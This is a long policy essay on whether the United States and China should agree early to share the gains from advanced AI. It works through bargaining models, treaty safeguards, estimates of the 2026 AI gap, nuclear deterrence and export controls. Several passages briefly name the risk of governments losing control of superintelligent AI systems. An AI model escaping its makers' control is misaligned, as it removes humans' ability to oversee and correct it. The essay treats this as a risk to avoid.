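Forethought argues that the two countries should make their deal as soon as possible. The argument starts from the claim that p has no predictable drift. If both governments are rational, share the same information and expect their estimate of p to be 0.6 next year, it should already be 0.6 today. A lead can have a predictable trend, for example because China is building chip factories that will open in three years, but p already takes those factories into account. (The chance of winning a war fought today is a different quantity, and it can have a trend.)

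News will still move p up or down. Suppose the odds are even now and next year's news will move p to 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability. The surplus falls from 9,800 units to 6,016 in both cases. If p starts somewhere else, some news will bring it closer to even and enlarge the surplus, but because the surplus is a concave function of p, the losses outweigh the gains on average. The expected surplus therefore shrinks as the two sides wait.

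A simpler proof doesn't rely on the surplus. Suppose the two countries would split the surplus equally whenever they made a deal. If they wait for the news, the side it favours will get 6,989 units and the other 3,011. The average is 5,000, which they can agree to give each other today. Any risk-averse government prefers a certain 5,000 to an even chance of 6,989 or 3,011. Under logarithmic utility, that gamble is worth only as much as a certain 4,587.

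The same reasoning works whatever rule would set the later shares. The two countries' average later shares always add up to the whole pie, so they can agree on those averages now, and both will prefer them to waiting. The proof assumes that the two sides agree on how likely each piece of news is and that the size of the pie does not depend on when they sign. It does not require logarithms or 50-50 odds. It shows only that a better early deal exists, and a country that is ahead may still hold out for more than its average later share.

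Forethought adds that the option of racing improves with time, which would give a government some reason to wait. But it improves only when measured in certainty equivalents. In the example, racing is worth 100 units to the United States today and will be worth either 3,981 or 2.5 after the news, an average of 1,992. Taking that average treats the government as indifferent to risk, which contradicts the model. The government's expected utility without a deal is 4p, which is 2 today and will be either 3.6 or 0.4 after the news. The average is still 2, so waiting does not improve the prospect of racing.

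Economists have known for decades that news can do harm in this way. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, described an economy in which people trade claims to corn that pay out in different future conditions. If an outsider knows which condition will occur and is about to announce it before anyone has traded, a community of risk-averse people would pay the outsider to keep quiet, because the announcement would create no corn and would take away their chance to insure. Hatchondo (2005), in *The Value of Information with Heterogeneous Agents and Partially Revealing Prices*, cites a survey of families with a gene that raises the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. In it, 57% of people declined a free test, and one reason was that they might lose their health insurance.

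Hirshleifer also identified two situations in which this conclusion weakens, and both matter for AI. The first is when people can use the news to decide what to produce. A farmer who learns next year's weather can plant the right crop, and governments that wait could learn which AI systems are safe to build or what resources in space are good for. *The Two Faces of Information* presents a model in which public information helps people adapt to shocks but makes it harder for them to share risks. News about who is winning the race mostly makes risks harder to share, while news about the technology is much more useful. A government that waits for one kind of news cannot easily avoid getting the other.

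The second situation is disagreement about who will win. Hirshleifer's example is a horse race that costs $100 to run, although knowing which horse is fastest is worth only $5 to society. The owners still hold the race because each is sure their horse is the fastest and expects to win bets on it. If Washington and Beijing each believe that next year's models will show their own side is more likely to win, both will expect better terms from waiting. Even overconfidence too mild to rule out a deal can therefore delay it.

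Research on environmental treaties gives a reason to sign early that does not depend on risk aversion. Kolstad (2005), in *Piercing the Veil of Uncertainty in Transboundary Pollution Agreements*, models two countries that could cut a shared pollutant but do not yet know how much each would benefit. Kolstad measures how hard it is to agree by how much one country would have to pay the other to accept the plan with the largest joint benefit. If their costs are equal, neither has to pay before they learn their benefits, because both expect to gain. Once they know, a country whose benefit is less than about 71% of the other's will lose from the plan unless the other compensates it.

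The evidence from this field is mixed, however. Kolstad cites Cooper's study of a century of public health agreements, which concluded that countries are unlikely to cooperate systematically while the benefits remain uncertain. Finus and Pintassilgo found that payments between countries can offset the harm from learning and may even make learning helpful. Kolstad's model excludes such payments as politically difficult. The United States and China would find them easier if they were dividing a huge and finely divisible pie, so the harm from learning would give them less reason to hurry.

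### How close this comes to a veil of ignorance

In *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, Forethought and finm (2026) conclude that deals made when no side knows who will win tend to reflect mutual benefit rather than bargaining power. The economist John Harsanyi used a veil of ignorance in 1955, before Rawls did, and showed that people behind it who maximise their expected utility will choose the arrangement with the largest weighted sum of everyone's utilities. Rawls thought they would instead protect whoever ended up worst off.

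The comparison fits well when the odds are even. An equal split then maximizes the sum of the two sides' logarithmic utilities and gives the best result for the worse-off side. It is also the Nash bargaining solution, because both sides have the same outside option. These three principles lead to different splits in general, so their agreement here is some help to negotiators.

The comparison with Rawls's veil is weaker when the odds are not even. Behind the veil, American officials would not know whether they were American or Chinese, but real officials know which country they represent and roughly how strong it is. The sum of the two logarithms is largest when each side gets 5,000 units, whatever p is, while the Nash solution gives the stronger side more whenever p differs from 0.5. So bargaining power affects an early deal too, and signing early only prevents the terms from becoming more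 lopsided.

The two governments may already know too much about who is ahead to bargain behind a thick veil of ignorance. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of China's and warns that the incentives to sign may be sensitive to that gap. But even if both governments know the size of the lead, p is still very uncertain, because nobody knows whether seven months would be decisive.

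### The danger of deciding too soon

The proof that both sides gain from signing early assumes that they understand the deal. Forethought treats the possibility that they may not as the main objection to early deals. For example, in the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people, struggling with hyperinflation and knowing little about shares, sold their vouchers almost at once for trivial sums, while a small group of insiders became extremely rich.

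Regret alone does not show that a deal was a mistake. A homeowner who buys fire insurance and never has a fire was still right to buy it. The Russians who sold their vouchers did make a mistake, because they did not know what they were giving up. A government could make the same mistake by trading its claim to resources in space for lower tariffs today.

Splitting all future resources equally would give the United States and China some protection against misjudging what will be valuable, because each would get half of everything. If one instead took the Moon and the other the asteroids, a single discovery could make one share worth far more than the other. Not knowing what will be valuable is therefore a stronger objection to trading particular resources than to agreeing on proportions.

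Proportions do not solve the problem of changing values. A country's aims may shift, especially if its leaders come to rely on AI advice they do not fully understand. Its government may also be replaced. *Re-election and Renegotiation*, by Buisseret and Bernhardt, studies negotiations in which one government may lose the next election, and cites the Paris climate agreement and the Iran nuclear deal as agreements that later administrations might not honour. A division meant to last for centuries would bind people who had no part in it and who might want something their predecessors never considered.

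People also disagree about whether a divided future would be good. Forethought thinks it would let people compare two systems and leave one for the other, and let the two sides make trades based on their different moral views. OscarD, commenting on the summary by Forethought and finm, worries more about war, threats and a wasteful scramble for resources in space, and would prefer the two countries to build one superintelligence together, with some influence for each. Another commenter, Michael Dickens, argues that if the countries could cooperate this closely, they should agree not to build superintelligence until there is broad agreement on how to do it safely.

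### Safeguards, and what they cost

Forethought suggests limiting how much anyone can commit in an early deal, for instance to 10% of an individual's eventual claim on future resources. Two states could do something similar by guaranteeing each other a minimum. Suppose the United States and China guarantee each other only 1,000 of the 10,000 units, whoever wins, and leave the other 8,000 open. At even odds, this raises each side's certainty equivalent from 100 units to 3,000, compared with 5,000 for a full equal split. So a guarantee of 10% each would provide much of the insurance while leaving most decisions to people who know more, though it would provide none if utility were linear.

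The parties could also agree on grounds for voiding the deal. Courts already release people from contracts they signed under duress or by mistake, though poor judgement is not usually enough. Forethought proposes broader grounds, and suggests that the parties name a future AI model to decide whether the deal was badly conceived given what they could have known at the time. This is easier to imagine between individuals than between great powers. The side that turned out stronger would ask for release, and would gain thousands of units if it succeeded. If release were easy, the weaker side would have no insurance when it needed it.

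Owen Cotton-Barratt, also replying to the summary, goes further and suggests that the parties could settle only the general principles of exchange and trust wiser people in the future to interpret them fairly. This would avoid locking in foolish terms, but a risk-averse government may find it hard to value a promise whose contents it does not know.

Expiry dates are the most familiar safeguard. Koremenos (2016), in *The Continent of International Law*, found that the typical agreement in a random sample of international agreements has one. Just over half of the environmental agreements and more than 80% of the economic ones do. Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, found that states use expiry dates more when uncertainty is greater and when they are more risk-averse.

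This looks like evidence against Forethought, since it suggests that states commit themselves for less time when they are uncertain. *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos, 2001) explains this preference with a model in which states learn from experience how an agreement divides the gains. The less sure they are of the division beforehand, the more they want to be able to renegotiate. But most treaties regulate what states do, such as the tariffs they charge, and the benefits may turn out to be lopsided. A power-sharing deal would fix the shares themselves, so it would remove the uncertainty about the division that makes renegotiation useful. States would still be unsure how much their shares were worth and whether they would always want them.

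Forethought's version is a deal in stages. The first stage would cover only resources likely to be useful within about 20 years, and the parties would commit to negotiating the next stage near the end of that period. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 similarly provided for a review after 30 years.

### Why renegotiation brings relative power back

When a fixed-term agreement ends, each side again considers what it would get without a deal. If one country has become much stronger, it would get more without one, so the new terms will favor it more than the old ones did. The first agreement therefore protects the weaker side only until its term ends.

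How much the two sides lose by renegotiating later depends on what they will know by then. Suppose again that the odds are even today, that the two sides always split the surplus equally, and that nearly all the resources come after the first term. A permanent equal split is worth 5,000 units to each. If they renegotiate when p has reached 0.9 or 0.1, the staged deal is worth 4,587 units to each today, a rather small loss. At 0.99 or 0.01 it is worth about 2,050. If one side has already gained a decisive strategic advantage, it has no reason to share, and the staged deal is worth 100 units, the same as no deal. A review after 20 years could easily come too late if an intelligence explosion took only a few years.

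The approaching review can make matters worse, because both governments would know the date and could race to be in the strongest position when it came. Forethought warns that the original deal might then break down before it expired. A government that expected this would have reason to start preparing as soon as it signed.

Making the agreement permanent, or hard to leave, would remove that incentive, but states do not always want this. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* argues that a state which expects to become more powerful will want compensation for accepting high exit costs, because it loses the chance to use its later strength to get better terms. When the odds are even, neither country expects to end up stronger, so both may accept the same high exit costs without compensation. That willingness will probably disappear once one of them is confident that it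 is pulling ahead.

A compromise would be to let a review change only some parts of the deal. The two countries could agree to revisit how they use resources in space, or what to do about a technology nobody had foreseen, while leaving the minimum shares alone. They would then benefit from what they had learned without bargaining again on the basis of their relative strength. But a stronger country can present almost any demand as a response to new knowledge. It might say that a new weapon had made the old monitoring rules obsolete, and propose new ones that would protect its advantage.

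## How far a lead in AI becomes power over a rival

The bargaining models start from p, the probability that the United States would prevail without a deal. Analysts can observe a lead in AI, measured in months of progress or in computing power, but they cannot observe p. A lead raises p only if better models speed up research, the results reach factories and armed forces, and the advantage survives the rival's response.

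*AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), gives an example from undersea sensing. Suppose that by 2030 AI makes progress in this field ten times faster. The next decade would then bring as much progress as a century at today's pace, and by 2040 missile submarines, which deter a nuclear attack because they are so hard to find, might no longer be safe.

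The gain could fail to appear at any step. New sensors need trials at sea, and a better AI model can't make those run much faster. If trials take 40% of the time and everything else goes ten times faster, the whole programme is only about twice as fast. Someone then has to build the sensors, place them across an ocean and persuade commanders to trust them. Meanwhile, the rival could build decoys, move missiles onto trucks or steal the design.

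Pruet and colleagues interviewed national security experts, many of whom considered adopting AI the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, compared a military that cannot absorb AI to a guest at a feast whose "jaw is wired shut".

A lead in AI also might not bring economic power. CNAS points out that AGI would have to do specific valuable tasks, and do them more cheaply than the alternatives. It lists five ways in which AGI could change the balance of power: economic growth, influence over the global information environment, new military capabilities, loss of control of the AI, and political effects at home and abroad. The last two could easily leave the leading country weaker, for example if its government lost control of its own AI systems or its workers revolted against mass unemployment.

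### How large the lead was in late 2026

Estimates of the gap between the best American and Chinese models run from about one month to about a year, mostly because they measure different things. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index, adjusted for their difficulty. On this index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

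In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which on some tests seemed to have caught up with the US frontier. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calculated that it was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on an index from the testing platform Artificial Analysis, which gives most weight to AI agents and short coding tasks. A preliminary estimate put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's index.

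The gap was much wider in hacking, which matters more for military power than the skills most tests measure. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall in tests by British and American government institutes, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). One test in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) measures whether a model can develop a complete attack from a software flaw it is given.

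Estimates from the autumn differ on whether the US lead over China is shrinking or likely to grow. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence, which put the performance gap in October at a record low of about 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year. This percentage is a poor guide to how long China would need to catch up, since the last few points on a test may be the hardest to gain. In September, Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported a four-month estimate by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. But in late November, Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) warned that the lag could grow to nine months as export controls and a crackdown on copying took effect.

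Most of these figures measure how long ago American companies had what Chinese companies have now. Bargaining depends more on how long China will need to reach today's American level, because that is how long the leader has to use its advantage. scaling01 estimated this for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic launched in April 2026. The fastest-improving Chinese companies would match it after almost nine months, and China would take eleven months at its national trend. Both figures are forecasts, so they are less certain than the backward-looking ones.

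Published results also leave out models that companies keep to themselves. scaling01 suspects that Kimi K3 seemed to catch up partly because American companies were holding back their most capable systems. If so, the American lead was larger than outsiders could measure.

The American lead in computing power is much larger and still growing. A Taiwanese news report from October, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), gives Epoch AI's latest estimates. The United States has acquired 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022, and its share of new capacity rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the computing power, because its chips are less capable. Epoch AI based its estimates on customs records, which may miss smuggled chips.

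Li (2026), in *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*, reported in September a less lopsided estimate by the Chinese engineer Wu Hequan, who put China at 21% of global computing capacity and the United States at 46%, and expected China to reach 30% by 2030. Wu was apparently counting computing of all kinds, which would explain much of the difference between the estimates. For training the largest models, the size of individual sites matters too. Cottier (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimates that Huawei's AI data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee.

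Chip production explains much of this gap. Graylin, a technology executive with 35 years' experience in China, writes in the spring 2026 essay *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that Chinese suppliers are one to two generations behind the best Western ones. China's chip shortage affects the use of AI models as well as their training. According to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies, admitted that it lacked the chips to offer its V4 Pro model to most customers. But the United States is also vulnerable, because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through packaging plants in Taiwan.

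China leads in much of what is needed to use AI in the physical world. Graylin notes that China accounts for 54% of the world's industrial robot installations and builds more new electricity capacity each year than all other countries combined. The United States leads in private AI investment, with $285.9 billion according to Stanford figures summarised in Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026).

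### What shortens a lead and what lengthens it

A follower can catch up by copying. The cheapest method is distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic says Chinese companies have stayed close through large-scale distillation and exploiting loopholes in export controls. Anthropic competes with these companies and wants tighter controls, so it benefits if this explanation is accepted. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) calls distillation a widely accepted industry technique. Graylin adds that about half the world's AI researchers come from China, which makes it hard to believe that most Chinese progress is copied.

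Nobody knows how much of the catching up is due to distillation. scaling01 found that since about autumn 2025 the leading Chinese companies had improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index, despite having fewer chips. That could be because of distillation, because the leader has already shown which approaches work, or because Chinese companies train specifically for the best-known tests.

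A copied model still needs chips to run on, and CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes Chinese developers smuggling chips and renting access to hardware abroad. Distillation becomes much harder if the leader stops letting outsiders use its best models, because Chinese companies couldn't query a system that an American company used only for its own research.

TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* warns that the first country to have AI that automates AI research might gain an expanding lead. Whether a modest lead would grow this way depends on how much the follower speeds up once it has such AI too.

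Suppose the United States is six months ahead when its models become good enough to make its AI research ten times faster. China has equally good models six months later. If its research also becomes ten times faster, it stays six months behind. But if China has too few chips for the necessary experiments and its research becomes only four times faster, the gap grows. The United States makes five years' worth of progress in six months. China starts six months later and needs 15 months for the same progress, so it reaches that point 15 months after the United States. After ten years' worth of progress, it is two years behind.

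If China could copy each American model three months after its completion, the American lead could never exceed three months. The lead would also shrink if progress became harder, because the United States, being ahead, would slow down first. Pruet and colleagues list the amount of computing and research needed for key advances among the main unknowns, so it is unclear how much a shortage of chips would hold China back.

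### The dispute over a decisive advantage

*Demonstrating Restraint* mentions that a country whose lead grew to 15 months of very fast progress might, on its own, design "wonder weapons", carry out devastating cyberattacks or run extremely persuasive influence campaigns. People who think a short lead could be decisive expect such capabilities to arrive together and faster than a rival can adapt. In their view, the lead has to last only long enough for the leader to disarm the rival or stop it from developing AI of its own.

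Graylin doubts that any lead in software would last, or that the leader could use it in time. The American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years, and competitors could likewise copy an advanced AI and improve it. Graylin thinks the leader's advantage could disappear within weeks or months unless it was willing to launch an untested system in an all-out attack.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker than it looks. The United States had a nuclear monopoly for four years, which was too short to exploit it fully, partly because it had few bombs at first. If research ran ten times faster, four months would bring almost as much progress as those four years did.

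Graylin's point about adoption is harder to answer. Approving a model for the US military's most sensitive work can take more than 12 months, and the armed forces reportedly planned operations against Iran in 2026 with a model that was 20 months old. Suppose China's models are six months behind America's, but its forces can use them six months after release. Chinese forces would then have the equivalent of a 12-month-old American model, eight months newer than the one US forces used. A government that feared losing a war would surely cut its approval times, though at the risk of fielding systems that fail.

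China's industrial capacity makes it even harder for the United States to turn a lead in software into dominance. An AI can quickly design a better drone, but building a million of them takes robots and new power stations, and China has more of both. If Chinese spies obtained the design, China might even gain more from it than the United States. Its industrial advantage would matter less if the decisive weapon were software, such as malware that shut down Chinese factories.

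### Nuclear retaliation

According to a commentary from LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, the most important strategic question is whether AGI would break nuclear deterrence. For example, one country's AI might disable another's arsenal. Deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after being hit first. To gain a decisive strategic advantage over a nuclear power, the country leading in AI would have to reduce the harm it expected from retaliation to a level it could accept.

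*Demonstrating Restraint* cites work by Coates, by Winter-Levy and Lalwani, and by Mitre and colleagues for the view that a decisive advantage would require meeting a whole set of demanding technical conditions. Coates concludes that these conditions make such an advantage unlikely even if only one country has powerful AI.

A hypothetical example shows why the standard is so high. Suppose the weaker side has 300 warheads that could reach the other's cities, and a surprise attack destroys 99% of them, leaving three. If missile defences have a 90% chance of stopping each one, there is still a 27% chance that at least one gets through. The attacker would also have to trust its estimates of 99% and 90% without having tested them against the real enemy, which could be adding missiles or preparing to launch them at the first warning.

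Experts have not settled the matter. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a Perry World House collection that Mitre co-edited, includes opposing views on whether AGI would fundamentally change the nuclear balance or mainly spread destructive capabilities to more actors. The submarine example suggests that a few decades' worth of progress in sensing, missile defence and hacking might together change the balance, even if progress in any one of them could not. I think Coates's conclusion is probably right for a lead of months at the present pace of research, but it is much less secure if one country gets decades ahead.

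Nuclear weapons also protect only some of what the two countries would be dividing. A government can credibly threaten to retaliate when it is about to be overthrown, but not when a rival takes over export markets or starts mining asteroids. China could therefore be quite safe from conquest and still end up with a small share of the world's wealth. In Forethought's example, deterrence might leave the loser with well over one unit, but it wouldn't guarantee the loser anything close to half.

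### How the race looks from China

A US lead in AI can change what Beijing demands only if Beijing believes the lead exists. Public statements are an imperfect guide to what Beijing believes, because Chinese state media have reason to play up the country's progress. But they suggest that many Chinese experts think the race in models is close and that models are only one part of a wider contest.

Zhang Yaqin, who founded Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research, told China Daily that the gap had narrowed from two or three years to two or three months. But Tang Jie, a computer scientist at the same university, said China still had to catch up in high-end chips and basic AI design. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a government research academy, also pointed to weaknesses in difficult reasoning and to the many incompatible software systems for Chinese chips, which slow developers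 down.

The two countries also seem to have different goals. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays by Chinese scholars, Lu Chuanying notes that China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI. In Lu's account, the United States treats AGI as the ultimate goal and concentrates resources on better models, while China treats general AI as infrastructure to spread through the economy. *Two Loops* (2026), from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, similarly describes a Chinese strategy of open models and rapid deployment, which it attributes partly to the shortage of advanced chips. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) also gives both industry constraints and government policy as reasons. So Chinese officials may think the race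 for AGI matters less, or they may have chosen this strategy because they expect to lose that race.

Chinese military thinkers take the danger of falling behind more seriously. In the same collection, Qi Haotian writes that AI could help the stronger side find and destroy the other's nuclear forces, and that the weaker side might then feel it had to use its weapons or lose them. Qi argues that neither country is willing to look weak in military AI, even though both could "win the race but lose security". Chinese analysts also do not separate American companies from the American state. *Demonstrating Restraint* cites research showing that after Google DeepMind's AlphaGo mastered the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of US power.

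Each government may also misjudge how far the other's AI has advanced. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* warns against assuming that great powers will see each other's progress clearly. A nuclear test is hard to miss, but CNAS thinks AGI might emerge gradually and out of sight, so the two sides could disagree about whether it had arrived.

### Why p is a range

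A simple formula shows how much of this uncertainty ends up in p. Let a be the probability that the United States is still ahead when AI becomes powerful enough to matter. Let d be the probability that a lead at that point proves decisive for whoever holds it. If it does not, the outcome depends on everything else, including industry, allies and nuclear weapons, and the United States can expect a share b. Then:

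p = a × d + b × (1 − d)

The formula assumes governments that are neutral towards risk. If b is 0.5, the results are as follows.

| Chance that a lead is decisive (d) | a = 60% | a = 75% | a = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| 30% | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| 80% | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.82 |

Even if the United States is 90% likely to stay ahead, p could be anywhere from 0.52 to 0.82. If Chinese industry would give China the advantage in a long contest, and b is only 0.4, the low end of that range falls to about 0.43. At that value, the United States would be the weaker party in the bargaining despite its lead in AI.

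The measurements in most news reports, such as months between models and shares of computing power, mainly help to estimate a. They help very little in estimating d, which depends on weapons nobody has built and on how a nuclear power would react to them. Better tests of AI models would therefore narrow the range only slightly.

Washington and Beijing could easily estimate these values differently. Suppose American officials believe that a is 0.9, d is 0.5 and b is 0.5, so their p is 0.70. Chinese officials think the race is closer and less important, so their values are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.4, and their p is 0.42. With the costs of fighting from the earlier example, 0.1 for the United States and 0.2 for China, the two could still agree, but only on an American share between 0.60 and 0.62.

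## How a larger lead changes the terms and the wish for a deal

A power-sharing deal offers the largest gains when the United States and China are equally likely to win the race. In Forethought's model, the winner gets 10,000 units of resources, the loser gets 1, and both governments value resources logarithmically. At even odds, 98% of the total is left as surplus after each side gets as much as racing is worth to it. If both governments instead give the United States a 90% chance of winning, racing is worth as much as a guaranteed 3,981 units to the United States and 2.5 to China, so the surplus falls to 60.2%. At a 95% chance, the surplus is 36.9%, and at 99% it is 8.8%.

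At any odds short of certainty, there is some deal that both sides prefer, but it may have to be very lopsided. Both sides prefer an even split only while p is between about 8% and 92%.

Between those limits the range of possible deals is very wide. At 90%, the American share could be anything from 40% to 99.97%, and Forethought leaves it to the negotiators to settle on a figure. Nash's rule picks one. If the United States gets x units and China gets y, the rule maximises (log x − 4p) × (log y − 4(1 − p)), the product of their gains in utility, where x and y add up to 10,000. Moving one unit from China to the United States raises the first gain by an amount proportional to 1/x and lowers the second by an amount proportional to 1/y. At the best division these effects cancel out, which gives

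x × (log x − 4p) = y × (log y − 4(1 − p))

This has no simple solution, but trial and error gives the shares below. The last two columns divide each side's share by what racing is worth to it, to show how much it would gain from the deal.

| American odds (p) | Surplus | American minimum | American share under Nash's rule | American share ÷ minimum | Chinese share ÷ minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
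| 50% | 98.0% | 100 | 50% | 50 | 50 |
| 70% | 93.5% | 631 | 69% | 11 | 197 |
| 90% | 60.2% | 3,981 | 88% | 2.2 | 459 |
| 95% | 36.9% | 6,310 | 94% | 1.5 | 393 |
| 99% | 8.8% | 9,120 | 98.5% | 1.08 | 139 |

The split stays close to the odds. At 90%, the United States gets 88%, even though it would settle for 40% and an equal division of the surplus would give it only 70%. China is more desperate for a deal, because even a few hundred units would be a huge improvement on its 2.5, so Washington can hold out for most of the surplus.

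Milder risk aversion hardly changes the split. If the United States has a 90% chance of winning the race, its share is about 91.5% with square-root utility and 90% with linear utility. A difference in caution between the two sides matters more. If China had logarithmic utility and American leaders were neutral toward risk, the American share would be about 98%. Each government therefore has a motive to look less afraid of the race than it is.

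### Better terms, but less reason to sign

As its lead grows, the United States gets better terms and needs a deal less, and the surplus that the two countries would gain from a deal shrinks. The American share rises fairly steadily, while the surplus falls slowly at first and then quickly. When the American odds rise from 50% to 80%, the share rises from 50% to 78%, while the surplus falls only from 98% to 84%. When the odds rise from 90% to 99%, the share rises by ten points and most of the surplus disappears.

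A deal is worth 50 times as much to the United States as racing when it has an even chance of winning the race, but only 8% more when its chance is 99%. That small gain might not justify a treaty that required costly inspections or a hard fight in the Senate.

A country with a large lead will also accept very little risk of betrayal. Suppose Washington fears that China will cheat and leave the United States with a single unit. It will then refuse any deal under which betrayal seems more likely than losing the race, because even a promise of everything would not make up for the risk. If the United States has a 99% chance of winning, a 1% risk of betrayal is enough to rule out every possible division. If its chance is 90%, it would accept the shares in the table only if it put the risk below about 9%. China would accept them even if it put the risk of American cheating at 86%.

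Forethought argues that the side that is behind will want to settle early, while the leader will have reason to wait. Suppose the United States' odds are 70%, and next year's news will move them to either 50% or 90%. If the two sides always divide the surplus equally in units, the United States would get 5,308 units now and either 5,000 or 6,989 later. It values that gamble at about 5,912 units, so it prefers to wait. China would get 4,692 now but values waiting at only 3,880. China can therefore offer the United States 5,995 units today and keep 4,005, which leaves both better off than waiting.

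But the leader's motive to wait depends on how the two countries divide the surplus. Under Nash's rule, the United States would rather sign at once, because it would get 6,885 units now and values the later gamble at only 6,651.

### When racing could ruin both

Suppose racing also carries a 20% chance of a catastrophe, such as losing control of a superintelligent system, that would leave each side with 1 unit, and that a deal would prevent it. Each side's expected utility from racing then falls by a fifth. If the United States has a 90% chance of winning, its expected utility drops from 3.6 to 2.88, so the least it will accept in a deal falls from 3,981 units to about 759.

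China's minimum falls only slightly, from 2.5 units to 2.1, because China expected little from the race anyway. The surplus rises from 60% to 92%, and the American share under Nash's rule falls from about 88% to 75%.

| American odds (p) | American minimum, no shared risk | American minimum, 20% risk | American share, no shared risk | American share, 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 40 | 50% | 50% |
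| 70% | 631 | 174 | 69% | 63% |
| 90% | 3,981 | 759 | 88% | 75% |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1,472 | 98.5% | 81% |

In the simpler model, where the losses from fighting are fixed, a danger that hurt both countries equally gave them more reason to agree but didn't change the split. But a catastrophe that destroys the winnings hurts the likely winner more. If the United States has a 90% chance of winning, the catastrophe lowers American expected utility by 0.72 and Chinese expected utility by 0.08. The country that is ahead should therefore be more worried, and willing to accept a smaller share in exchange for safety.

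Once the risk exceeds about 7.5%, even a United States that was certain to win the race would accept an equal split.

But this works only if the leader believes in the danger. If American officials put the risk at 2%, their minimum at 90% falls only to 3,373 units. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would do what its makers intended. They also quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang warning that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed worse. In the model, the country that is behind is the most tempted to accept such a risk, since ruin would leave it hardly worse off than defeat. Real governments may consider human extinction far worse than losing a race, which would lower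 both minimums further.

The deal also has to reduce the danger. A treaty that divided future resources but let both countries build superintelligence as fast as before would do little about it. If the deal only halved the risk, to 10%, the American minimum at 90% would be 1,585 units instead of 759.

A larger lead might also make the race safer, which would again weaken the leader's interest in a deal. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy lead would let the United States slow down at the critical moment and spend the time on safety. Suppose a growing lead raised the American odds of winning from 70% to 90% and cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 5%. The American minimum would rise from 174 units to 2,630, so Washington would be harder to persuade to make a deal.

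### The case for export controls as leverage

American export controls restrict sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Supporters of the controls want to slow China's AI development, and many also argue that a longer American lead would help in negotiations.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two possible futures. In one, Washington closes the gaps in its controls and stops Chinese companies from copying American models, and by 2028 the United States is 12 to 24 months ahead. This lead gives it "significant leverage" to win Beijing's cooperation on AI governance, strategic competition and trade. In the other, Chinese models are only months behind, competition pushes companies in both countries to release models without prudent safety checks, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic concludes that talks on safety are most likely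 to succeed when the American lead is large.

Chris McGuire, who led US–China AI policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, makes a more detailed case for pressure in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. He argues that Beijing will not accept limits on its AI while it thinks it can catch up. In his view, Washington could let China catch up and hope for good faith, wait for an AI equivalent of the Cuban missile crisis, or, as he prefers, tighten the controls until the American lead grows from eight months to 18 or 24. He argues that if Chinese leaders saw a wide and growing gap, they would have reason to welcome even modest limits on American AI. They would also be more likely to comply, for fear that superior American systems would detect violations.

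In the model, controls that raise the American odds from 70% to 90% also raise the American share of the pie from 69% to 88%. But they do not solve the problem that worries McGuire, because at 70% China already stands to gain far more from a deal than the United States does. McGuire's argument makes sense if Chinese leaders do not accept the model's premises, perhaps because they expect to close the gap or doubt that the loser would be left with almost nothing. A longer lead could change their minds on both points.

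The effect of a larger lead on American thinking is less clear. McGuire explains why China would want limits on American AI once the gap was wide, but says little about why Washington would agree to them.

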